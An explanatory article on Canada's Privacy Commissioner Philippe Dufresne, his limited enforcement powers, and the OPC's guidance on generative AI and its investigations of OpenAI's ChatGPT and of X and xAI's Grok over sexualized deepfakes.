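# Philippe Dufresne and the enforcement of Canadian privacy law against generative AI

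## Dufresne's powers and the rules he published for generative AI

Philippe Dufresne is a Canadian lawyer who became Privacy Commissioner of Canada on 27 June 2022. He heads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal body that oversees how government departments and businesses handle personal information. Personal information is information about an identifiable individual, whether or not it is true. Under him the OPC has investigated two generative AI products, which learn from very large collections of data to produce text, images or sound on request. He published findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT in May 2026 and on Grok, the chatbot and image generator of X Corp. and xAI, a month later. The statute he worked under lets him conclude that a company has broken the law and recommend a remedy, but not order the remedy or impose a fine.

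### The Commissioner and the law

Before becoming privacy commissioner, Dufresne was Senior General Counsel of the Canadian Human Rights Commission and then, from 2015, Law Clerk of the House of Commons, its chief legal officer. He has appeared before the Supreme Court of Canada 15 times. A privacy commissioner serves for seven years, and the government consults the leader of each recognized party before filling the post, as paNOW reported in *PM tabs chief legal officer at House of Commons* (2022).

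The Commissioner is an agent of Parliament, an officer who answers to the Senate and the House of Commons rather than to a minister, so Dufresne addressed his annual report, the OPC's *Prioritizing privacy in a data-driven world* (2025), to the Speakers of the two houses. Agents of Parliament are less independent in funding, which they still have to seek through a minister's portfolio. Nancy Bélanger, the Commissioner of Lobbying and also an agent of Parliament, objected to that arrangement before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2026).

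The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), in force since 2001, governs how private-sector organizations handle personal information in the course of commercial activities. Two of its rules matter most in cases about AI.

Under the consent rule, a company generally needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose information about them, and the consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to. Express consent is actively given. Implied consent is inferred from the circumstances, and it is generally not enough for sensitive information or for uses that people would not expect. "Publicly available" information is exempt, but the term covers only a short list of categories set by regulation, such as telephone directories and public registries. A photograph or post that anyone can see online is only publicly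 accessible, so a company still needs consent to use it. This requirement applies to developers who train their models by scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages.

The other rule is the appropriate purposes test in subsection 5(3). A company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The test applies in addition to the consent requirement, so a company can fail it even when every user has consented.

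A PIPEDA case starts with a complaint, either from a member of the public or from the Commissioner himself if he has reasonable grounds. Investigators then collect evidence, which they can compel a company to supply. Dufresne told members of Parliament that he has no difficulty with the law at this stage (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). The OPC next sends the company a preliminary report with its provisional conclusions and recommendations, and the company replies. In its final report, the OPC calls the complaint "well-founded" if it finds that the company broke the law. It adds "conditionally resolved" if the company has committed to fixes that the OPC accepts, and then monitors whether the company carries them out.

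Some cases do not reach a finding. In Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), dated 3 December, the company made commitments about how users recover hacked or disabled accounts. In return, the Commissioner suspended an investigation he had opened himself. He will discontinue it if Meta keeps its commitments. If he thinks Meta has not kept them, he must give it written notice and 30 days to fix the problem before resuming the investigation.

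When a company refuses to follow his recommendations, the Commissioner can apply to the Federal Court, which, unlike him, can issue orders. The court hears the matter afresh rather than reviewing his report, so he has to prove the breach again.

The OPC's case against Facebook, now Meta, shows how badly and how slowly this can go. It began with a 2018 complaint about a third-party app called "thisisyourdigitallife". Only 272 Canadians installed the app, but by Facebook's estimate it may have obtained the data of more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic that intervened in the case. The OPC, then under Dufresne's predecessor, found that Facebook had neither obtained meaningful consent nor safeguarded the data, and sued in 2020. Users had agreed to terms of service of about 4,500 words and a data policy of about 9,100. The Federal Court dismissed the application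 in 2023. Justice Michael Manson pointed to an "evidentiary vacuum" on consent, according to Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA*.

Dufresne won the appeal in September 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal held that Facebook had invited millions of apps onto its platform without adequately supervising them, and that the lower court had erred in law by not engaging with the evidence of this (summarized in EverythingGP's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear Facebook privacy case*, 2025). Three months later, the appeal court suspended its order while Facebook sought a further appeal, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. According to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, the Supreme Court must settle what meaningful consent requires and how closely a company must monitor the third parties to which it passes data.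 Swift's *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* (2026) reports that the judges repeatedly put Facebook's lawyer on the defensive at the hearing on 19 March 2026. They reserved judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* records no decision as of its latest entry, on 3 July 2026, so Facebook was still under no enforceable order more than eight years after the complaint.

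Regulators elsewhere do not depend on a judge in this way. Dufresne's favourite example is the case of 23andMe, a genetic testing company whose data breach affected nearly 7 million people, almost 320,000 of them Canadians. He and the British regulator investigated the breach together and reached the same findings. The British regulator then fined the company, but Dufresne told members of Parliament that he could only make a recommendation.

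Some provincial regulators also have enforcement powers that Dufresne lacks. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own private-sector privacy laws. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can issue binding orders. Since September 2023 it has also been able to impose administrative monetary penalties, which are fines without a criminal prosecution, of up to C$10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, but only a court can impose fines there, after a prosecution. When the four regulators investigate a company together, as they did with ChatGPT, they can agree on every finding but have very different powers to enforce it. Dufresne has asked Parliament for the power to issue orders and impose fines.

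### The principles of December 2023

With no power to impose rules, Dufresne has relied heavily on explaining in advance how he and his counterparts read the existing ones. The main Canadian text is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023). All of the country's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities issued it together on 7 December 2023, at a symposium that the OPC hosted in Ottawa. There are nine principles:

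1. Legal authority and consent: know and document the legal basis for using personal information at every stage from training to decommissioning, and where that basis is consent, make sure that it is valid and meaningful.
2. Appropriate purposes: apply the reasonable-person test to the system and to the particular use of it.
3. Necessity and proportionality: use anonymized, synthetic or de-identified data where personal information is not required.
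4. Openness: tell people what information the system takes in, how, when and why.
5. Accountability: be able to demonstrate compliance, and carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written review of a product's privacy risks and of the measures against them.
6. Individual access: give people a way to see and correct information about them, including information contained in a model.
7. Limiting collection, use and disclosure: take only what the stated purpose needs.
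8. Accuracy: keep personal information as correct and current as its use demands.
9. Safeguards: protect the information, and guard against attacks particular to these systems, such as prompts written to slip past a filter.

Most of this applies PIPEDA's existing terms to a new technology, but two of the interpretations go further than a company might have expected. Under the first principle, a system that infers something about an identifiable person, such as by producing outputs about them, is collecting personal information, and that collection needs its own legal authority. A chatbot that produces a biography of a real person therefore raises a privacy question at that moment, however its developer obtained the training data. Under the seventh, the regulators reject the idea that anyone may take data because it is accessible online. They also warn developers against justifying indiscriminate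 collection by the many purposes a generative system might one day serve. This is awkward for developers of general-purpose models, because the models' commercial appeal is their wide range of uses.

The regulators divide the duties between those who build the technology and those who use it in their work. Developers and providers decide how a system operates and what it learns from, so they have the duties that only they can perform. They should filter personal information out of training data where possible, and publish where the data came from and the legal authority for obtaining it. Before release, they should have testers attack the system to find inappropriate uses, then limit those uses through technical measures or a policy that binds users. After launch, they should watch for misuse, correct the system when they find it, and have a process for updating a model whose training data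 turns out to be wrong. The regulators also ask for independent audits and for outputs that can be traced and explained. A developer that believes its outputs cannot be explained should tell its customers.

An organization that uses such a system, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, has to justify using it. It should have evidence that the tool is necessary and likely to work, not just potentially useful. It should tell people when a generative system plays a part in a decision about them. It stays responsible for the decision and, if the decision is significant, should give people a way to challenge it and request human review. Staff should keep personal information out of prompts where they reasonably can, and should not try to re-identify people in data stripped of names. A company that trains an existing model further on its own data also counts as a user, although the regulators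 accept that one organization may be both a developer and a user.

The regulators call uses that are off limits "no-go zones" and tie them to the appropriate purposes test. The established ones include profiling that may lead to discriminatory treatment contrary to human rights law, and using personal information for purposes known or likely to cause significant harm. The regulators added three that they expected to emerge for generative AI. The first is making content for malicious purposes, such as a deepfake (a realistic fabricated image, video or voice) that gets past an authentication system, or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The second is using chatbots to deliberately nudge people into revealing personal information, and the third is generating and publishing false or defamatory information about someone.

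The regulators wrote cautiously that such zones "may include" these purposes, and that no investigation or court had yet ruled on any of them in the context of generative AI. Dufresne was firmer later, when a member of Parliament asked him how to regulate deepfakes better. He cited the 2023 text and said that there were guardrails already. In that text, however, the regulators had only predicted how they would apply a general test, and none of them had applied it to an image generator by then. The OPC later had occasion to do so in the Grok investigation.

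The principles are intended to help organizations apply Canadian privacy law to generative AI. They do not bind companies, and the text makes clear that they do not bind the regulators in a particular case either. But many of the items phrased as "should" restate what a statute already requires, so a company would be wrong to treat them all as optional. *Canadian privacy regulators weigh in on how to comply with privacy laws*, a lawyers' note on Mondaq, advised businesses at the time that the content was likely to influence future investigations and decisions.

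### Statements with other regulators

The Canadian principles were one of a series of non-binding joint texts that privacy authorities began to issue in 2023. In the OPC's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada hosts successful meetings of G7 Data Protection* (2025), Dufresne argued for such texts because a company that operates in many countries can more easily follow one set of expectations than a dozen, and because this consistency better protects individuals.

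The early texts dealt mainly with training data and whether existing law applied. In June 2023, the G7 data protection authorities, including Canada's, issued a statement on generative AI. They said existing privacy law already covered the technology and asked developers to build in privacy from the design stage. On 24 August 2023, the OPC and eleven authorities from other countries published a statement on data scraping, addressed mainly to social media companies. They argued that publicly accessible personal information is still subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions and that platforms have a duty to protect it from scrapers.

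A follow-up statement in October 2024 addressed AI directly, saying that platforms must also comply with privacy law when they train language models on their own users' posts. This filled a gap, because the first statement had treated platforms mostly as guardians of other people's data. The G7 authorities also issued a statement on trustworthy AI that month, arguing for their own role in overseeing the technology.

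The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of more than 130 authorities, addressed the same questions in an October 2023 resolution on generative AI and a 2025 resolution on the use of personal data to train AI models. At its September 2025 meeting in Seoul, members elected Dufresne chair for two years, making him the first Canadian commissioner to hold the position, according to the OPC's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada elected to lead international forum* (2025).

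In 2025 and 2026 the emphasis moved towards children and fabricated images. Dufresne hosted the G7 privacy authorities in Chelsea, Quebec, on 18 and 19 June 2025. In a general joint statement, the authorities said that companies that consider privacy from the start can innovate at lower cost and win trust, and that companies should protect the best interests of children online.

The statement of 23 February 2026 on AI-generated imagery was much more pointed. The 61 authorities that signed it named no company, but they singled out image and video generation built into widely accessible social media platforms. By then, Dufresne had already extended his investigation of X to its chatbot. A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly coordinated the statement, and the signatories included Dufresne and the regulators of Alberta, British Columbia, Quebec, and Newfoundland and Labrador. The full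 list is in the copy published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026).

They set out four expectations for any organization that develops or uses such systems. The organization should have robust safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery and other harmful material. It should be open about what its system can do and what happens to those who misuse it. It should give people an accessible way to request the removal of harmful content, and respond rapidly. It should also provide stronger safeguards for children and information suited to their age.

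The demand for rapid removal is the practical addition to the 2023 principles, because it addresses the person in the picture, who may never have used the product. The signatories also said they aimed to share information about how they approach enforcement, as far as their laws allow. X and xAI are based in the United States, but no U.S. authority signed.

The G7 authorities returned to the subject in Paris on 25 and 26 June 2026, with Dufresne attending both for Canada and as chair of the Global Privacy Assembly. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026) used weaker language than before. It recognized the spread of intimate deepfakes, notably of children, but only noted the enforcement that "some" authorities had undertaken. The authorities were more definite on age assurance, the methods websites use to establish how old a user is, and adopted a separate statement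 asking that these methods preserve privacy. They also discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with considerable autonomy. They listed reduced human intervention and an increasingly complex supply chain as concerns, but promised only to continue sharing information.

The most recent text is a resolution on AI in health care and health research, which Canada's privacy and information regulators passed at their annual meeting in Ottawa in September 2026 and released on 29 October. Dufresne and the federal Information Commissioner, Caroline Maynard, hosted the meeting. The regulators want AI systems in health to meet six principles: to be privacy protective, valid and reliable, safe, human rights affirming, transparent, and accountable. They also recommend ways for developers and health care providers to manage such systems, and ask research ethics boards to train their members to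 review studies that involve AI.

The main difference between the resolution and the 2023 principles is that the resolution's first requests are to governments, which the regulators urge to review or adopt legislation so that AI systems meet the six principles. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds call for the* (2026), they also want the law, and not only guidance, to require everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care to have a framework for governing it.

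## The investigation of OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

When Canada's privacy regulators issued their principles for generative AI in December 2023, four of them had already been investigating ChatGPT for about seven months. The case began when one person complained to the OPC that OpenAI, ChatGPT's American developer, had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. The OPC announced an investigation on 4 April 2023, as Lifshitz, Hung and Crimi recount in *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation* (2026). In May, the OPC closed the complaint and opened a wider case on its own initiative, jointly with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta.

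The four regulators published their conclusions on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They judged only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the case opened. OpenAI had since retired GPT-3.5 from ChatGPT in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They considered newer safeguards only to decide whether OpenAI had fixed the problems they found.

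Investigators interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT in the OPC's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Much of what the regulators know about the training data and safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI's submissions.

OpenAI also argued that Canadian law did not cover anything it did before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada. The regulators disagreed. The company acknowledged that it had used data about people in Canada to develop ChatGPT, which it then offered there commercially, and it still had the data and was still training on it.

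### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI trained each model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes vast amounts of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and adjusts billions of numerical weights to better predict the next token. OpenAI took more than 99 per cent of this text from publicly accessible websites, partly with its own scraping tool and partly from existing collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of over 250 billion web pages. It licensed the rest from media outlets and other suppliers.

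Fine-tuning then makes the model more useful in conversation and less likely to give harmful answers. Human trainers write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, and OpenAI also uses a selection of users' chats.

The two stages affect different people. The pre-training data may include information about anyone mentioned on a web page, even people who have never used ChatGPT, while the chats come from users. OpenAI called the personal information in its training data incidental. The regulators accepted that OpenAI did not exclusively target such information, but found that the company had collected significant amounts of it for training.

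### Purposes: a legitimate product, an overbroad collection

All four regulators accepted that developing and offering ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but they found OpenAI's data collection overbroad, and so in breach of the appropriate purposes test and its provincial equivalents. OpenAI had excluded pirated and adult material and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details, but not social media, discussion forums or websites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the data must have included medical information, information about children and people's opinions of one another, some of them false.

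OpenAI replied that a general-purpose model has to learn from informal, everyday language, and that no less intrusive method could produce a model as capable. The regulators pointed out that during the investigation OpenAI had developed a filter that masks personal details before training. In their view, this proved that a less invasive method would have been available "with innovation and forethought". This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because building a filter later does not prove that OpenAI could have built one in time for GPT-3.5, and the regulators themselves acknowledged that it may have faced technical hurdles. But leaving out forums and children's websites would not have required a new tool.

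OpenAI's use of chats passed the same test. The company had used only a small subset of them, separated them from user accounts, removed some identifiers with another company's filter and told its reviewers to leave out personal information. The regulators found the remaining risk proportionate to the benefit and dismissed this part of the case.

### Consent for scraped data and for chats

OpenAI did not generally claim the exemption for "publicly available" information, but the regulators explained why it would have failed. The federal exemption does not cover social media profiles. Alberta's version can depend on whether it is reasonable to assume that the person supplied the information, but scraping also collects what others have posted about that person. OpenAI suggested that the exemption might cover some licensed news archives, but licensed material made up less than 1 per cent of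 the pre-training data.

OpenAI relied instead on implied consent. It pointed to the benefits of AI and said it was impossible to notify everyone mentioned on a web page. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that implied consent was not enough, because some of the scraped data was sensitive and people had not expected OpenAI to use it this way.

OpenAI could cite a 2025 Alberta court ruling about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, in which the judge held that people who post online without using privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators accepted that such people may have a weaker expectation of privacy, but not that they have none. Search engines at the time led users to existing pages, whereas ChatGPT composed new text that might be false. Some of the posts were decades old, and their writers could not have foreseen the technology.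 People described in someone else's post might not even have known about it.

OpenAI's use of chats also failed the consent test, although it had passed the purposes test. OpenAI warned users once, when they created an account, that it might review their chats and train on them. People who used ChatGPT without an account, which became possible in April 2024, saw the warning only after sending their first message. Until that month, users who switched off training in their settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design. OpenAI reported that a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The regulators replied that people don't try to opt out of a practice they don't know about. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent.

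They reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT answers that disclose sensitive information or information people would not expect it to disclose. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-3.5 blocked "private or sensitive" information 98 per cent of the time and GPT-4 blocked it every time. But the company had no measure of how often the models repeated opinions or rumours about people.

### Accuracy, openness, retention and accountability

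PIPEDA requires personal information to be as accurate as its use demands, so a wedding speech needs less accuracy than the assessment of a job application. OpenAI's tests on subjects such as history and mathematics implied that between 20 and 50 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject. The company had never tested how accurate the models were about people. Its standing warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a user could check. In one of the investigators' tests, ChatGPT wrongly connected an academic with a research project and reaffirmed the claim when asked again.

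OpenAI has since published accuracy tests. In one, models answering questions about people without web search averaged 41 per cent correct. In a newer test, a GPT-5 model writing short biographies had an error rate of 1 per cent with web search and 3.7 per cent without. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI described the subjects of its biography tests as notable figures, so the result is a poor guide to what ChatGPT would write about an ordinary person.

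On openness, the regulators found OpenAI's description of its sources too vague. A help page mentioned "publicly available" information on the internet, but readers might not realize that this could include their own old forum posts.

OpenAI had also released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information, and it had no schedule for deleting the raw scraped data. The regulators treated these gaps and the missing accuracy tests as a failure of accountability. Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, said OpenAI had launched ChatGPT "without having fully addressed known privacy issues".

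### What happens to a request from someone with a common name

Suppose Jennifer Smith, a woman in Ottawa, finds that ChatGPT gives a false account of her career. She asks OpenAI to show her the information it holds about her, correct it and delete it.

If someone named Jennifer Smith has a ChatGPT account, she can download her account details and chats. The investigators found that some of the files took technical skill to open and were very hard to read. Finding her information in the training data is more difficult, because OpenAI doesn't index it by person. The company searches for something it can link to her alone, such as an email address or telephone number. If a web page gives only her name, OpenAI will confirm that the name is in its data and tell her nothing more, since the page may be about another Jennifer Smith, who also has a right to privacy.

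ChatGPT generates its answers from statistical relationships between words, so OpenAI cannot correct an error by changing an entry in a database. When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model if it can verify that the information is about that person and is wrong. If that does not work, it puts the person's verified details, such as their name, on a blocklist. Filters check prompts and answers against the list and stop ChatGPT from answering questions about the person or displaying the details. Blocking a common name could also affect everyone who shares it, and OpenAI told the regulators that it considers shared names case by case.

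OpenAI also cannot delete her information from a trained model. Each piece of training text slightly changed a huge number of weights, and the company has no record of which text changed which weight. It uses the blocklist again and removes her verified details from future training data, but this does not change the existing model.

Both correction and deletion therefore depend on whether OpenAI can verify the request, and if it cannot, it will not even block the false information. The company gave the regulators no figures on how often it can verify a request. The regulators considered this gap especially serious because OpenAI had collected the data without valid consent.

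The OPC nevertheless accepted that OpenAI's newer measures resolve the problem under federal law. The company can now prompt the model to search the web for current information about someone who has asked for a correction. The OPC also reasoned that information OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not be that person's personal information. This reasoning does little to help Jennifer Smith, whose colleagues might easily recognize her from a text that gives her name, job and city but no email address.

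### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

The most important change is the filter that OpenAI now runs on scraped pages, licensed data and chats before training, to mask details such as the names and telephone numbers of private individuals. It is meant to treat public figures differently, and might mask their home address but keep their business address. On a public benchmark, after OpenAI had adapted the filter to a small part of the test data, it caught 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6 per cent. These rates are impressive, but the 1 or 2 per cent it missed could amount to a great deal of personal information in trillions of words of training data.

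OpenAI also made commitments with deadlines, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* and the full report set out:

- On publication of the findings: a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices and training data.
- By 6 August 2026: a fuller explanation of where its training data comes from, and a notice about training that people without an account see before their first message.
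- By 6 November 2026: data exports that are easier to read, with information on how to challenge them; confirmation that it keeps retired datasets out of model development; and a test of a measure to make its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives.
- Every quarter until it has met all the commitments: a report to the four regulators, with evidence.

The regulators had originally asked OpenAI for much more than it committed to. They recommended that it stop collecting data from sources such as social media and forums, and that it either make its models "untrain" data collected without consent or show why this was impossible. They acknowledged that OpenAI's commitments differed from the recommendations in many respects, but the OPC accepted them as meeting the recommendations' intent.

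In May, paNOW quoted a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had published the blog post. News outlets do not seem to have reported whether the company met the August and November deadlines. The regulators should be able to tell from the quarterly reports, but OpenAI did not commit to making them public.

In *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws*, White attributed the use of recommendations rather than penalties to OpenAI's cooperation, but Dufresne could not have imposed a penalty.

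### Why the same facts led to different outcomes

| Regulator | Outcome | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (OPC) | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | Nothing, if OpenAI keeps its commitments |
| British Columbia | Well-founded and unresolved | Consent for scraped data |
| Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved | Consent for scraped data |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; no finding on openness or accuracy | Consent and retention |

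The OPC could treat implied consent as flexible, depending on what people expect and how much risk remains, but the laws of British Columbia and Alberta are more specific. Outside special cases such as insurance, a company without express consent can rely only on information the person voluntarily gave it for the purpose in question, or it must have notified the person and given them a reasonable chance to refuse. People whose forum posts OpenAI scraped had given it nothing and received no notice, and a better filter does not change that. The two provincial regulators therefore concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for this data, and the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) repeats this conclusion. But the regulators declined to rule on future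 models or any they had not examined.

Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information considered consent possible, because a website could tell its users, when they post, that others may collect their words to train AI. But OpenAI would have to check that its sources had done so, and it could not show that it had checked. The Commission also applied a Quebec rule, in force since September 2023, that a service's privacy settings must be at the most protective level by default. ChatGPT's setting for training on chats was on by default. OpenAI argued that the rule covers only the disclosure of information to others, but the Commission replied that it also covers collection and use.

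The OPC allowed OpenAI to keep retired datasets in a restricted archive as a scientific reference. The Quebec regulator wants the company either to tell users specifically about the archive or to destroy or anonymize the data. It will consider OpenAI's response when it decides whether to investigate further or issue orders. OpenAI could therefore meet all its commitments to Dufresne and still be breaking the law in three provinces.

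### The argument from changed expectations

The OPC found that implied consent could be valid for OpenAI's new models, though it had not been for the old ones, and called the consent issue conditionally resolved. It reasoned that people are now more likely to expect developers to train on public web pages, because ChatGPT is widely used and search engines routinely show AI-written summaries. The OPC considered this expectation sufficient when combined with the filter and OpenAI's promised explanations. It also cited the Supreme Court's view that the interpretation of a statute can evolve with technology.

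The argument works reasonably well for someone who posts on a public forum today but badly for a post from 2009, and the regulators had counted the age of such posts against OpenAI when they judged GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The OPC conceded that future training data will probably still include old posts, as well as posts that other people made without the subject's knowledge, but accepted this because it expects the filter to leave only a small amount of such information. For the people whose information is in those posts, the case for implied consent therefore depends almost entirely on the filter rather than on what they expect.

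The filter masks personal details before training, but OpenAI still collects and keeps the raw pages, and PIPEDA requires consent for collection as well as use. It is also somewhat uncomfortable to give OpenAI credit for public familiarity that its own unlawfully trained product did much to create. Other companies may not be able to use the same argument. In *OpenAI Investigation Highlights The Need For Privacy Law Reform In Canada*, Wasser (2026) advised developers of novel technologies that they probably cannot rely on implied consent for uses that people would not expect.

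In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Teresa Scassa (2026) wrote that implied consent can be a convenient fiction, but that here it "moves closer to fantasy". In her view, the OPC was using implied consent in place of "legitimate interests", a basis in European law that lets organizations use personal data without consent, subject to safeguards. She blamed the outdated statute more than Dufresne, and saw real value in a negotiated solution that probably avoided litigation, which is a considerable advantage after the Facebook case.

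### OpenAI's objections and the case for a new law

OpenAI rejected the findings and maintained that its existing practices and newer safeguards complied with the laws in most respects. The regulators responded largely that OpenAI had applied the newer safeguards only to later models, not to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The company also argued that the laws may not suit technologies whose developers have no direct relationship with the people whose information is in the data. The regulators replied that the laws are technology-neutral and that only Parliament and the provincial legislatures can change them.

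Wasser, who advises businesses at the law firm McMillan, argued more broadly that some legitimate businesses can operate only by stretching consent under PIPEDA "almost to the breaking point", and that some may be unable to comply fully with the provincial laws. The regulators partly agree. British Columbia's commissioner, Michael Harvey, wrote to the responsible provincial minister that the consent rules no longer suit a data-driven world, and proposed considering legitimate interests as an alternative, with safeguards. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, also wants new legislation, but does not accept the law's age as an excuse. She pointed out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT nearly two decades after privacy law began to apply to Canadian businesses.

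A newer law would not necessarily be more favourable to AI companies. Of the four laws, only Quebec's has been overhauled recently, and Scassa noted that it was the least favourable to OpenAI. She left open whether Quebec's law protects privacy better or unnecessarily hinders new technology.

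## The investigations of X and its Grok chatbot, 2025 to 2026

Dufresne opened two investigations of X, Elon Musk's social media platform. The first, opened in February 2025, concerns whether X lawfully used Canadians' personal information to train AI models. The second, opened in January 2026, concerns sexualized deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of identifiable people. The OPC published its findings on the deepfakes within five months, compared with three years for ChatGPT, but has not published findings from the first investigation.

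### The training-data investigation

Brian Masse, a New Democrat member of Parliament, wrote to Dufresne in February 2025 to ask whether X was putting Canadians' personal information at risk. Dufresne replied that he would examine how the platform collected, used and disclosed personal data to train AI, as Bronskill (2025) reported in *Canadian privacy commissioner to investigate X’s use of personal data*. Masse had also raised the use of X on parliamentarians' and government employees' devices, which Dufresne said was outside his jurisdiction. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced the investigation on 27 February in *Privacy Commissioner investigation into complaint about social media platform X* (2025), which did not name the complainant.

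As of early December 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has published no finding in this case and has not announced that it is closed. Its annual report for the year to March 2026, *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026), describes a selection of closed investigations that does not include this one.

The June 2026 report on deepfakes did not settle the earlier investigation of X Corp., because it does not decide whether X could train models on Canadians' posts. It deals with two complaints that Dufresne initiated himself on 15 January, one against X Corp. and one against xAI, the company that develops Grok. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) had at first presented the deepfake inquiry and the earlier case as one. Its *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026) describes the deepfake inquiry as an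 expansion of the existing investigation of X Corp., together with a new investigation of xAI. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, also puts all the steps in a single timeline.

The ChatGPT findings do not settle that question either. OpenAI could argue that it had no way to contact everyone mentioned on a scraped web page, whereas X has a direct relationship with its users and could ask them. X would have more difficulty asking people who have no account but appear in other people's posts.

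### How Grok came to produce the images

xAI released Grok in November 2023, and people can use it in three ways. Grok on X is a chatbot inside the platform, which X Corp. provides. Standalone Grok is xAI's own app and website. @Grok is an account on X that xAI operates, and it replies when users tag it in a thread. Images from Grok on X and Standalone Grok stay private unless the user shares them, but anything @Grok produces in a public thread is public by default.

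The main source for what happened is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of 11 June. It gives this chronology:

- August 2024: Grok on X begins to generate images, using another company's model.
- December 2024: xAI introduces its own image model, Aurora, on Grok on X and Standalone Grok.
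- March 2025: @Grok begins to generate images from text. About a month later, it can also edit existing images.
- July 2025: xAI replaces Aurora with Grok Imagine, which is better at preserving a person's face in an edited picture.
- 23 and 24 December 2025: an "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X, including those posted by other people. It takes the user to Standalone Grok.
- 28 December: the companies learn that people are using Grok to make sexual images without consent, and start to investigate. The @Grok account posts an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls.
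- 8 January 2026: xAI blocks such requests to @Grok and limits image generation through that account to paying X subscribers.
- 14 January: xAI extends the block to Grok on X and Standalone Grok. Dufresne informs the companies that he is investigating, and announces it the next day.

The companies blamed "adversarial users" who had disguised their requests in harmless-sounding language. The companies could have foreseen that some users would try this, particularly since Musk and xAI had positioned Grok as more permissive than its competitors, as BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* notes.

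### Estimates of Grok's output

Nobody knows how many sexualized deepfakes Grok made. The OPC collected worldwide estimates from the press and from two nonprofits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, and asked the companies for their own figures.

| Figure | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 sexualized deepfakes an hour | By 8 January 2026 | Press reports |
| 1.8 million sexualized images | 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Press reports |
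| About 3 million sexualized deepfakes, including more than 23,000 images of children | 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
| Over half of a sample of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire; 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger | 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | AI Forensics |
| 126 posts removed as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery | Up to 6 March 2026 | X Corp., from reports by users in Canada |

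When Dufresne presented the findings in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), he used the hourly figure and attributed it to researchers. At 6,000 an hour, Grok would have made about 1.6 million images in those eleven days, close to the estimate of 1.8 million. The Center's estimate implies a rate of more than 11,000 an hour. The OPC did not try to reconcile the figures and took no position on the total. It concluded only that the images were on the companies' platforms, which the companies had not denied.

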